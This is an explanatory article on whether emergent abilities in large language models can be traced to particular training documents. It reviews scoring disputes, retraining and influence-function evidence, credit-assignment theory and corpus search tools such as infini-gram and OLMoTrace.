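# Whether emergent capabilities in large models can be traced to specific training examples

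## What emergence is, and what tracing it would mean

Emergent capabilities are abilities that nobody set out to teach and that appear in large AI models but not in smaller ones of the same design. Three-digit addition is a standard example. A small language model, a program that continues a piece of text, gets such sums wrong almost every time, while a larger one gets many of them right. Both learned from text that people had mostly written for other purposes. Whether anyone can trace the larger model's new ability to particular pieces of text matters for practical as well as scientific reasons. A developer who could find the text behind a dangerous ability could remove that text to keep the next model from learning the same ability.

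### How a language model learns

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model does this at each position in an enormous body of text, called the corpus. The loss measures how poor each prediction is, and equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 100 per cent gives a loss of zero. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to slightly reduce the loss on that batch. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller, selected set of material, for example to make the model follow instructions.

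This procedure does not specifically target addition or translation. Models can still learn them because many tasks can be written as a text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), an explainer from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of asking a model to complete a sentence that begins "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is". It also notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could multiply two-digit numbers without explicit training in multiplication. "Explicit" here means that its developers did not set multiplication exercises as a goal; the corpus may still have contained multiplication.

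Every passage in the corpus adjusts the same parameters, and the finished model contains no record of which passage changed which parameter. Researchers therefore can't simply look up where an ability came from and have to investigate it.

### A definition and a curve

Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the usual definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022): an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extending the trend of the smaller models.

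"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" illustrates emergence with a plot of arithmetic accuracy against the number of operations spent on training. The test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The accuracy of GPT-3 models stays close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then rises sharply at about 2·10^22 operations, which corresponds to a model with 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the sharp rise comes at about 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters.

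Researchers had already misjudged at least once where performance would start to improve like this. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture was to blame. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's larger PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

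According to the same paper, the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, because a model trained on better text may acquire the ability with less computation. The paper also notes that many model families, including GPT-3, train models of every size on the same number of examples. A small GPT-3 model that cannot add has therefore been trained on as much text as a larger one that can, so the text cannot be the whole cause. Tracing an emergent capability to training examples therefore means claiming that a model large enough to learn from those examples needed them to acquire the capability.

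### The quarrel over scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that sudden jumps in performance often come from how the test is scored. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following (N/c)^α with c positive and α negative. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which also changes smoothly. If the test gives a point only when the whole answer is correct, the chance of a point is roughly that probability raised to the power of the answer's length in tokens.

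For an answer ten tokens long, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The middle column climbs steadily. The last column crawls along the floor and then shoots up, though nothing sudden has happened to the model. A short test makes matters worse, since on a hundred questions the models in the first two rows would most likely score exactly zero. (The calculation treats each token as independent of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is false, and use it as an approximation.)

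"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether emergence depends on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers replaced the sudden jump in performance with smooth improvement as models grew. Under the original strict scoring but with a much larger test, even the smallest models scored above chance. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which other researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92 per cent of the reported cases appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full credit or none on a multiple-choice question.

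Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss on the correct answer was improving in models whose scores were still near chance. They thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer perfectly. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a sharp threshold, since a model gets no credit until it ranks the right option first. When they instead scored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the truth, the jumps disappeared. Still, they wrote in their limitations section that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the published cases look like mirages.

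Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on one English and Chinese corpus. They saved copies during training and plotted each copy's score on twelve tests against its pretraining loss instead of its size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of the tests, the score improved from the beginning. The other four were two sets of exam questions (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese) and two sets of school mathematics problems. On these, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss dropped to about 2.2, and only then began to improve. A loss of 2.2 means that the model assigns the right next token a probability of about one in nine, taking the geometric average over the corpus.

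Du and colleagues then repeated the two examination tests with continuous measures. The probability of the correct option showed the same sharp bend. The Brier score did fall before the threshold, but they explain why this need not support Schaeffer and colleagues. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.75. A model that starts with confident, wrong probabilities can come down to 0.75 just by learning to spread probability evenly across the options. Before the threshold, the models got no better than 0.75. A smooth curve can therefore show a model becoming suitably unsure without learning anything about the subject of the test.

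This is good evidence that at least some corners remain when the scoring changes, though Du and colleagues tried continuous measures only on the examinations and not on the mathematics problems. They then proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not. The figure of 2.2 is specific to their corpus and tokenization, and they warn that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable. A more basic limit for tracing is that the loss is an average over everything the model reads. A threshold in that average shows that the ability arrives once the model has learned the corpus well enough, but not which part of the corpus produced it.

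### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not others, since researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), overall training loss fell smoothly while different grammatical abilities improved at different points in training. For most of these abilities, a continuous measure of the model's preference for the correct sentence rose over the same interval as its accuracy. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probability of a correct token rose sharply within a short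 stretch of training, at a point that differed from run to run.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the same data and settings can produce a smooth curve or an abrupt one, depending on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Older charts usually show a single run at each model size, so some of their sharp bends may be partly due to chance.

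Standards for claiming emergence have therefore risen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a jump in behaviour persists with a different measure, subset of test questions or prompt wording. It also recommends checking whether experiments on the model's internals reveal a mechanism behind the jump. Barez and colleagues say it is still an open question which jumps reflect real changes inside the model.

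*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability that looks sudden on a coarse measure but gradual on a fine one should count as emergent. For tracing, it makes sense to count it, because an ability that grew gradually still has an origin. Here, "emergent capability" means an ability that is absent or near chance in smaller models, or early in training, and present in larger models, or later in training, whether the change is sudden or gradual.

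The scoring problem remains after that decision, because it affects any experiment that removes text and looks for damage. With the ten-token answer, a removal that lowers a model's chance of getting each token right from 95 to 90 per cent lowers its strict score from 60 to 35 per cent. A removal that lowers the chance per token from 60 to 50 per cent causes a larger loss of skill, but the strict score only falls from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent, and a short test would most likely miss it. An experimenter who used only the strict score could report that the first set of documents was crucial and the second irrelevant, when the second mattered more.

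### Three ways a model could come by an ability

Suppose a model correctly completes "347 + 285 =". There are three broad accounts of how it got there.

The first account is memorisation, in which the corpus contained this exact sum with its answer and the model reproduces what it stored. The second is direct learning, in which the corpus contained many other worked additions and the model learned from them a method it can apply to new numbers. The third is diffuse learning, in which the skill comes from a great many passages, such as price lists, dates, numbered pages and computer code. Most of these do not show addition, but each contributes a little to the model's handling of digits, order and carrying.

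Each account makes a different prediction about what happens if someone trains the model again without the suspected text.

| Account | Text to remove | Effect on the original test questions | Effect on new questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Passages that contain the answers | Score falls | None, since the model could not do these anyway |
| Direct learning | Examples that show the skill | Score falls | Score falls as well |
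| Diffuse learning | Any small, chosen set | Little or none | Little or none |

Testing a model on new questions distinguishes memorisation from direct and diffuse learning. Direct and diffuse learning are harder to tell apart, because a corpus may hold thousands of worked additions, and removing a few hundred would then have little effect in either case. The experimenter has to remove nearly all of them and train a model on the remaining text. If the model still learns to add, it must have learned from something else. If it doesn't, the experimenter also has to train a model with the same amount of text removed at random, to check that the failure isn't simply due to having less training data.

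A model may also do all three at once, storing common small sums and using a general method for the rest. Removing training examples can also change the retrained model in ways nobody was looking for. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which deleting some people's personal information from a corpus made the model memorise more of the personal information that remained.

When learning is extremely diffuse, there may be no list of responsible examples to find. Barez and colleagues describe work by Chan and colleagues, who trained models on artificial sequences and looked for in-context learning, the ability to do a new task from examples in the prompt without further training. This ability appeared only when items came in bursts and the data included a long tail of rare classes. It did not appear when the same content was spread evenly. Burstiness is a property of how the whole dataset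 is arranged, so no single sequence could have taught the model this ability.

### Three things "traced" can mean

Reports that someone has traced a model's ability to its training data can rest on three quite different findings.

The weakest tracing claim is that the training data contains a passage matching the output. Search tools can now compare a model's output with trillions of tokens of training text and show where the same words occur. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model's short biography of Celine Dion matches the corpus phrase after phrase. That makes memorisation plausible, but a passage can be in the corpus without having affected the output, particularly if the same facts appear in many other places. Failing to find a match doesn't rule out influence from the training text either, since a model that translates or reasons may combine material from many sources without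 repeating any of them word for word.

A stronger finding is that an influence function ranks the passage as influential. Influence functions use the finished model to estimate how its output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. They can find connections that a text search cannot. Barez and colleagues asked which documents lay behind a model's translation into Chinese of a paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog. Among the highest-ranked was a text about a singer's career that alternates English and Chinese sentences. It is unrelated to dogs but shows translation, as one would expect if the model had learned translation directly. However, nobody removed the document from the training data to test whether the model would translate worse.

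The strongest finding, and the only causal one, is that a model retrained without the passage, or without the set of passages, lacks the ability. Calling a text the cause of an ability is a claim about what would have happened without that text. A search for matching words has no bearing on that claim, and an influence estimate only offers a prediction. The estimate describes the effect of a very small change to a model that has already finished training. Actually removing the text changes the whole course of training, and an ability that arrives abruptly may respond in a way that no small change would reveal. Barez and colleagues list other weaknesses of influence estimates: approximation errors that build up over training, differences between runs, and heavy demands on memory and computation.

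Even a retraining test needs careful design. If either of two passages is enough to teach a model something, removing only one changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Researchers therefore have to remove whole groups of passages, which can show that a group mattered but not how much each passage contributed.

Almost nobody can run this test on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. One comparison takes at least two complete pretraining runs, one with the suspected text and one without. Because outcomes vary with the random seed, each version should be trained several times, and training each five times would mean ten full runs to test a single suspicion. Zhao and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to train large models repeatedly. For their experiments on real language models, they took two small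 ones, reset the upper layer eighty times for each mixture of training data, and continued training from there. The leading developers also do not publish their corpora, so outsiders cannot find the suspected text and remove it.

Barez and colleagues call controlled changes to the training data the strongest possible evidence, but say that researchers seldom make them at realistic scales because of the cost. They cite a study by O'Brien and colleagues as a notable exception. It trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with different filters on the text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each run took about 2.3·10^22 operations, almost exactly the amount at which GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes some that appear only with up to a hundred times as much computation,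 and frontier models have since used even more. At those scales, claims about which text produced an ability rest on text matches, influence estimates, or the hope that findings from small retrained models also hold for large ones.

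## What theory says about how examples add up to a capability

Even with unlimited money for retraining, an experimenter would have to decide how many documents to remove at once, and the result can depend on that number. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 equally useful documents that carry a certain pattern, and a model acquires the corresponding skill once it has seen any 200 of them. The model still acquires the skill if the experimenter removes one document, 500, or even 800, but not if the experimenter removes 801, because only 199 remain.

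Testing every document on its own would require retraining the model a thousand times, and every retrained model would keep the skill. The measured effects would add up to zero, even though no model could acquire the skill without the group. Adding up single-document scores therefore gives the wrong answer for the group. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that many practical attribution methods still do this because searching through all possible groups takes too much computation. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports that an estimate accounting for overlap between examples predicted the results of removing groups substantially better than earlier influence methods.

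### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value is game theory's standard way to divide credit for a joint result. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied it to training data. Suppose we add the documents to the corpus one at a time in a random order, retrain after each, and credit each document with the change in performance when it is added. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the example, whichever document is added 200th gets all the credit. Every document is equally likely to be the 200th, so each has a Shapley value of 1/1,000.

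If V(S) is the performance of a model trained on the set of documents S, and n is the number of documents, the value of document i is

φ_i = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out document i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. In the example, the difference in the square brackets is 1 when S holds exactly 199 documents and 0 otherwise. The sets of that size together contribute 1, and dividing by n gives 1/1,000. Ghorbani and Zou chose the formula because, apart from a constant multiplier, it is the only one that meets three conditions. The conditions are that a document that never changes performance gets a value of zero, two documents that always contribute equally get equal values, and a document's value for the sum of two performance scores is the sum of its values for each score.

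The figure of 1/1,000 is a document's share of the credit, not a prediction of what removing it would do. Five hundred documents account for half the credit, yet the model can lose all of them and keep the skill. The value also depends on what else is in the corpus. Adding another thousand equally useful documents would reduce each original document's value to 1/2,000. Ghorbani and Zou warn that a value holds only for a given learning algorithm, performance measure and set of other training data.

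The same difficulty arises in an election won 11–0, where no single vote made the difference. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause decisive. Five other voters would have to switch before one vote decided the election, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the example, 800 other documents would have to be removed before one became decisive, so each document's responsibility is 1/801.

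| Documents needed for the skill, out of 1,000 | Effect of removing one | Shapley value of each | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| 200 | None | 1/1,000 | 1/801 |
| 999 | None | 1/1,000 | 1/2 |
| 1,000 | Skill lost | 1/1,000 | 1 |

The Shapley value doesn't show how many spare documents there are, which is the most useful fact for someone who wants to remove a skill. It is also impractical to calculate exactly, because that requires a trained model for every possible subset, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate it from a sample of random orders. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) avoids retraining by dividing up the fall in loss within a single run.

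Redundancy hides influence in real models as well. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter language model GPT-Neo, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique and the other 500 consisted of 100 questions with five near-identical answers each. Training on a unique record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the duplicated answers about five times as closely as the unique ones, on a standard measure of text overlap. An investigator who removed records one at a time would have wrongly concluded that the models had memorised the duplicated answers less well than the unique ones.

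### Rare cases that depend on one example

Redundancy is not a problem when the training data contains only one example of something. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued mathematically that an accurate learner has to memorise many such examples. The argument concerns classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "bird" to photographs. Feldman treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of a particular species in foliage, and assumes that a classifier cannot label a subpopulation reliably until it has trained on an example from it. In long-tailed data, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so many appear exactly once.

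An example that appears once may represent a subpopulation that will turn up again in the test, or it may be a freak. The classifier has no way to tell which, so it can only catch the useful ones by memorising the freaks too. Feldman's bound puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the classifier gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once among the n training examples. Feldman considers 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A classifier that fails to fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible classifier.

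Of the theories considered here, this one most clearly predicts that single examples can be traced. Feldman defines memorisation by a retraining test that measures how much more likely the classifier is to get an example's label right when that example is in the training data. Memorisation in this sense covers more than reproducing a stored answer, because a memorised label also helps with new members of the same subpopulation.

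Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for individual training images that improve accuracy on particular test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70 per cent of the training images, and compared models that had seen a given image with models that had not. They found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, and for 1,298 of those only one training image had such an effect. In most pairs, the two images visibly resembled each other.

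This is good causal evidence because it comes from actual retraining, but the affected images make up less than 3 per cent of the test set. The method also fails to detect the influence of redundant examples. In the worked example, a random 70 per cent of the documents is about 700, far more than the 200 required for the skill, so each document's measured influence would be practically zero.

The argument that memorisation is necessary relies on theoretical settings, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether these resemble typical datasets. In a language model, a subpopulation seen only once most naturally corresponds to an obscure fact. The argument fits three-digit addition poorly, because a model that has learned the method can add numbers unlike any it has seen. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help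 Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can combine memorised rare examples. If so, one example could affect performance beyond its own subpopulation.

### Skills learned in order of usefulness

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory meant for skills as well as facts. They suppose that what a model knows consists of separate units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a method for adding numbers, and a model either has it or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the usefulness follows a power law: the k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions

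p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. After a model has learned the first n quanta, its loss exceeds the lowest achievable level by an amount proportional to n^−α. Overall loss therefore falls smoothly even though each skill arrives at a stroke.

To connect quanta to training examples, the theory also assumes that a model needs some fixed number τ of examples that use a quantum before it can learn that quantum. A corpus of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of the k-th quantum, so the model learns every quantum for which D·p_k is at least τ. The number of quanta learned grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). This applies the reasoning of the worked example, where τ was 200, to all skills at once.

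Under these assumptions, a skill traces to a group of documents that use it, and an experimenter has to remove all but τ − 1 of them to eliminate the skill. This takes many removals for a common skill but only a few for one that the corpus barely supports. Model size has a similar effect. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/C quanta, and removing examples of the last one to fit could let a competing quantum take its place. These assumptions therefore imply that newly emerged abilities should be the easiest to remove, which an experimenter could test.

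Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on a dataset they had built to satisfy it. It contained 500 small tasks, each of which required a network to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of bits was odd or even. Some tasks were much more common than others, following a power law. As the amount of data or the size of the networks increased, the networks abruptly learned one task after another, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

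Language models fitted the theory less neatly. In Pythia, a public family of models, the loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend on several quanta, as height depends on many genes. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small jumps can imitate any smooth curve. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation, and say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers a smoother theory, which predicts how fast loss falls with more data using only measured statistics of the text.

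The assumption that skills are independent matters even more for tracing. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites studies in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill, and others in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If long multiplication requires addition, removing the addition examples could prevent a model from learning long multiplication, even though none of the removed documents contained any multiplication.

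### Combinations that no document shows

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, centre their theory on combining skills. They start from the measured fall in loss as models and corpora grow, and leave aside how training works. They assume that understanding any short text takes k skills, picked at random from a large set. In one of their examples, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, a sense of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations. Arora and Goyal also assume that multiple-choice questions about the texts would reveal a model's misunderstandings, and that errors on those questions closely track its excess loss, the part of the loss not caused by the unpredictability of language itself.

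Suppose a model makes mistakes on a share θ of the texts. Because every text mixes skills at random, those mistakes cannot all fall on the same large group of skills. In an equivalent form of Arora and Goyal's theorem, at least a share 1 − a of the skills has an error rate no higher than b·θ, provided that

k · θ · D(ab‖a) > H(θ)

with b greater than 1 and ab less than 1. H(θ) is the entropy −θ log θ − (1−θ) log(1−θ), and D(q‖a) = q log(q/a) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−a)) measures how far apart two probabilities are. For a model that errs on 10 per cent of texts that each use eight skills, the formula guarantees that at least 80 per cent of skills have an error rate of about 31 per cent or less. If each text uses sixteen skills, the guarantee improves to about 24 per cent.

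Arora and Goyal get their surprising result by joining texts together. Two joined texts use twice as many skills and contain at most twice the error, so if scaling up halves the excess loss, the guarantee for single skills then holds for pairs. They assume that a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, so three such increases extend the guarantee to sets of eight. In their example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens handles 10,000 skills well individually. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would handle most sets of eight. There are about 10^32 such sets, so the corpus can contain at most a tiny fraction of them.

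If this is correct, someone who looks for documents that demonstrate a particular combination of skills will often find none, and cannot block the combination by removing such documents. Removing the documents behind one of the component skills might block it, but would also damage every other combination that uses that skill. The theory does not estimate that damage, because it takes the model's loss as given and does not model the effect of any particular document.

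Arora and Goyal's theory also guarantees competence only on most combinations of skills, not on any particular one, and only for texts like those in the corpus. Real documents do not mix skills at random. Chemistry papers, for example, combine chemistry with laboratory practice far more often than with rhyme. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of topics, but say that their theory cannot predict how quickly the loss falls within each one. If a dangerous skill combines two specialities that people seldom write about together, the theory therefore gives little more than a reason to suspect that a model has it.

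### Scattered links that join up

Arora and Goyal expect competence to grow gradually. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) propose how scattered examples could instead produce a sudden change. Percolation theory studies networks whose points become linked at random. When there are few links, the network consists of small, separate clusters. Past a critical number of links, the clusters merge, and one comes to contain a large part of the network.

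Lubana and colleagues trained a small language model on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided among ten classes. Under the language's rules, a man can walk but a telephone cannot, and the model sees only some of the permitted pairs of entity and property. If it has read about a tall man, a tall lawyer and a man walking, the shared property "tall" connects the lawyer to the man, so the model could infer that lawyers walk without having read it. If every observed pair counts as a link, a large cluster should form at about √(E·K) links, where E is the number of entities and K the number of properties. That is about 4,000 links for this language, out of 16.2 million possible pairs.

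The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps, and at about 1,000 it learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Its accuracy on descriptive properties stayed near 15 per cent until roughly 10,000 steps, then rose to between 30 and 35 per cent. Lubana and colleagues calculated that memorised pairs could have raised accuracy to 20 per cent at most, so the model must have been inferring pairs it had never seen.

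Lubana and colleagues then changed the number of descriptive properties. According to the formula, the point of emergence should move with the square root of that number, so four times as many properties would take twice as much training. The ability to match entities with descriptive properties shifted as predicted, while the model learned grammar and subject–verb–object rules at the same point as before. This experiment changed the training data itself, and it shows that the structure of a corpus can determine when an ability appears. The formula failed on a second ability, unscrambling sentences. For sentences that describe properties, the point of emergence moved with the 1.5th power of the number of properties, so four times as many would take eight times as much training. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this result.

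The percolation model predicts diffuse learning. Like the 200th document in the worked example, the link that finally joins two clusters matters only because of the links before it. In a different training order, another link would have joined them. Narrower inferences may still be traceable to a group of sentences. For example, removing every sentence that gives lawyers a property would cut lawyers off from the network, leaving the model no basis for inferring that they walk.

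The artificial language helps the theory because its classes have no properties in common, so a model can safely infer that two things sharing a property belong to the same class. In English, lawyers and telephones can both be old, and a model that always made this inference would conclude that telephones walk. The experiment also varied the amount of data, whereas emergence is usually defined in terms of model size. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) makes the same objection to an earlier theory that defined emergence by the ratio of texts to skills.

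### Why the threshold moves

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that whether a given number of examples is enough can depend on what else the corpus contains. The worked example and the quantization model's τ both assume that a fixed number is enough regardless of the rest of the corpus. The researchers mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with 70 million parameters on the mixture. The models recalled almost none of the biographies when these made up a quarter of the mixture or less. Above 30 per cent, recall rose steadily. At 20 per cent, recall stayed near zero even after a much longer run in which the model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

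Larger models needed biographies to make up a smaller share of the mixture. Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity: a model reduces its loss most by storing whatever is most useful across the whole mixture, so it does not store the biographies until they are common enough or the model is large enough. They saw similar jumps when the task was to calculate the slope between two points, so the effect is not limited to facts. The result fits the quantization model's idea that skills compete for parameters, but not the idea that a skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn. It also means that a developer might eliminate a skill by adding enough unrelated text, without removing any document that teaches it.

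The threshold also depends on chance, since the point at which an ability appears varies with the random seed. In a more realistic version of the worked example, 200 documents would therefore give the model some probability of acquiring the skill. Experiments on induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it, test whether abilities in language models build up from accumulated examples as these theories predict. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquired abilities earlier and more often. They could also make an ability appear earlier by copying attention patterns, which determine the previous tokens a model draws on, from a later stage of training into an earlier one. The earlier model had evidently learned most of what the task required and lacked one component.

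## Searching the training text for matching passages

According to most of these theories, a skill depends on how often certain material appears in the training corpus. Anyone can check this frequency if the developer has published the corpus. Some researchers search the corpus for passages that match a piece of the model's output. Others count how much text in the corpus is relevant to each of thousands of test questions, and check whether the model does better on questions with more relevant text.

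### How to search trillions of tokens

Searches usually look for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, so "the cat sat" is a 3-gram. Reading a whole corpus for every query would take far too long, so *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that prepares an index called a suffix array. The index has an entry for every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that runs from that position to the end. All the entries beginning "the cat sat" are therefore next to each other. A program finds them by checking whether the phrase belongs before or after the middle of the list, then repeating this on the half that remains. Searching five trillion tokens takes about 43 such steps. The number of matching entries is the number of times the phrase occurs.

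The infini-gram index stores positions in the text instead of copies of it. The index and the text together take up seven bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for the five trillion tokens covered. Counting a phrase in one corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Many questions concern two phrases that occur far apart in the same document, such as a poet's name and a birthplace. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced WIMBD, a counting and search platform that researchers use for such pairs. But a count over the whole corpus doesn't show how much of the corpus a partly trained model had already processed. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore counted terms batch by batch, in the order the model trained on them. Searching about two trillion tokens for 10,000 terms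 took roughly a day on 900 processors.

### From an answer back to the text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that uses an infini-gram index to connect a chatbot's answers to its training text. The system covers all 4.6 trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its OLMo-2-32B-Instruct model.

OLMoTrace first finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training text and isn't part of a longer matching stretch. It then discards most of them, keeping about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. To choose which to keep, it multiplies together the frequencies of each stretch's tokens and selects the stretches with the smallest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each selected stretch, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents by the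 words they share with the whole exchange, giving more weight to unusual words. The search takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

In one example, OLMo correctly answered a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. One line of its working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things out of ten, appears word for word in the data from the final stage of training. The match doesn't prove that OLMo copied the line, because a model that had learned the method would write much the same thing in the usual notation. It also doesn't explain how OLMo decided what to calculate.

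Jiacheng Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the retrieved documents as causes of the output. The system's selection method is another reason for caution. If a phrase occurs in thousands of documents, the user sees a random ten, and there is no reason to think those ten mattered more than the rest. Because the system also selects for rare wording, it is better at finding the source of a phrase than the source of a skill, since the text that teaches addition, for example, may consist of very ordinary symbols.

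Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, each changed name broke the match into short fragments that occur in many programs, and the true source no longer ranked first.

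*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search method that tolerates changed, added and missing words. It represents each word by a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings have similar lists. For the query "olympics gold medal", it first collects words similar to "olympics", then two-word continuations similar to "olympics gold". Before adding each word, it drops candidates that never occur in the corpus, which keeps their number manageable. Searching 1.4 trillion tokens typically takes less than 0.3 seconds. The method found test questions in training corpora that exact searches had missed. However, it can also match phrases that mean different things. For example, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62 on a scale where identical phrases score 1. The search also follows word order, so it can still miss a thoroughly rewritten sentence.

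An exact search can miss much of the training text that helps a model reproduce a passage. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could produce exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the corpus and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. When they also deleted text that shared shorter runs of tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

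Some of the surviving passages had near-copies elsewhere in the corpus, or shorter fragments that together covered them. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having stored the passage. An investigator therefore cannot tell from a failed search alone whether the model memorised a near-copy or used a general skill.

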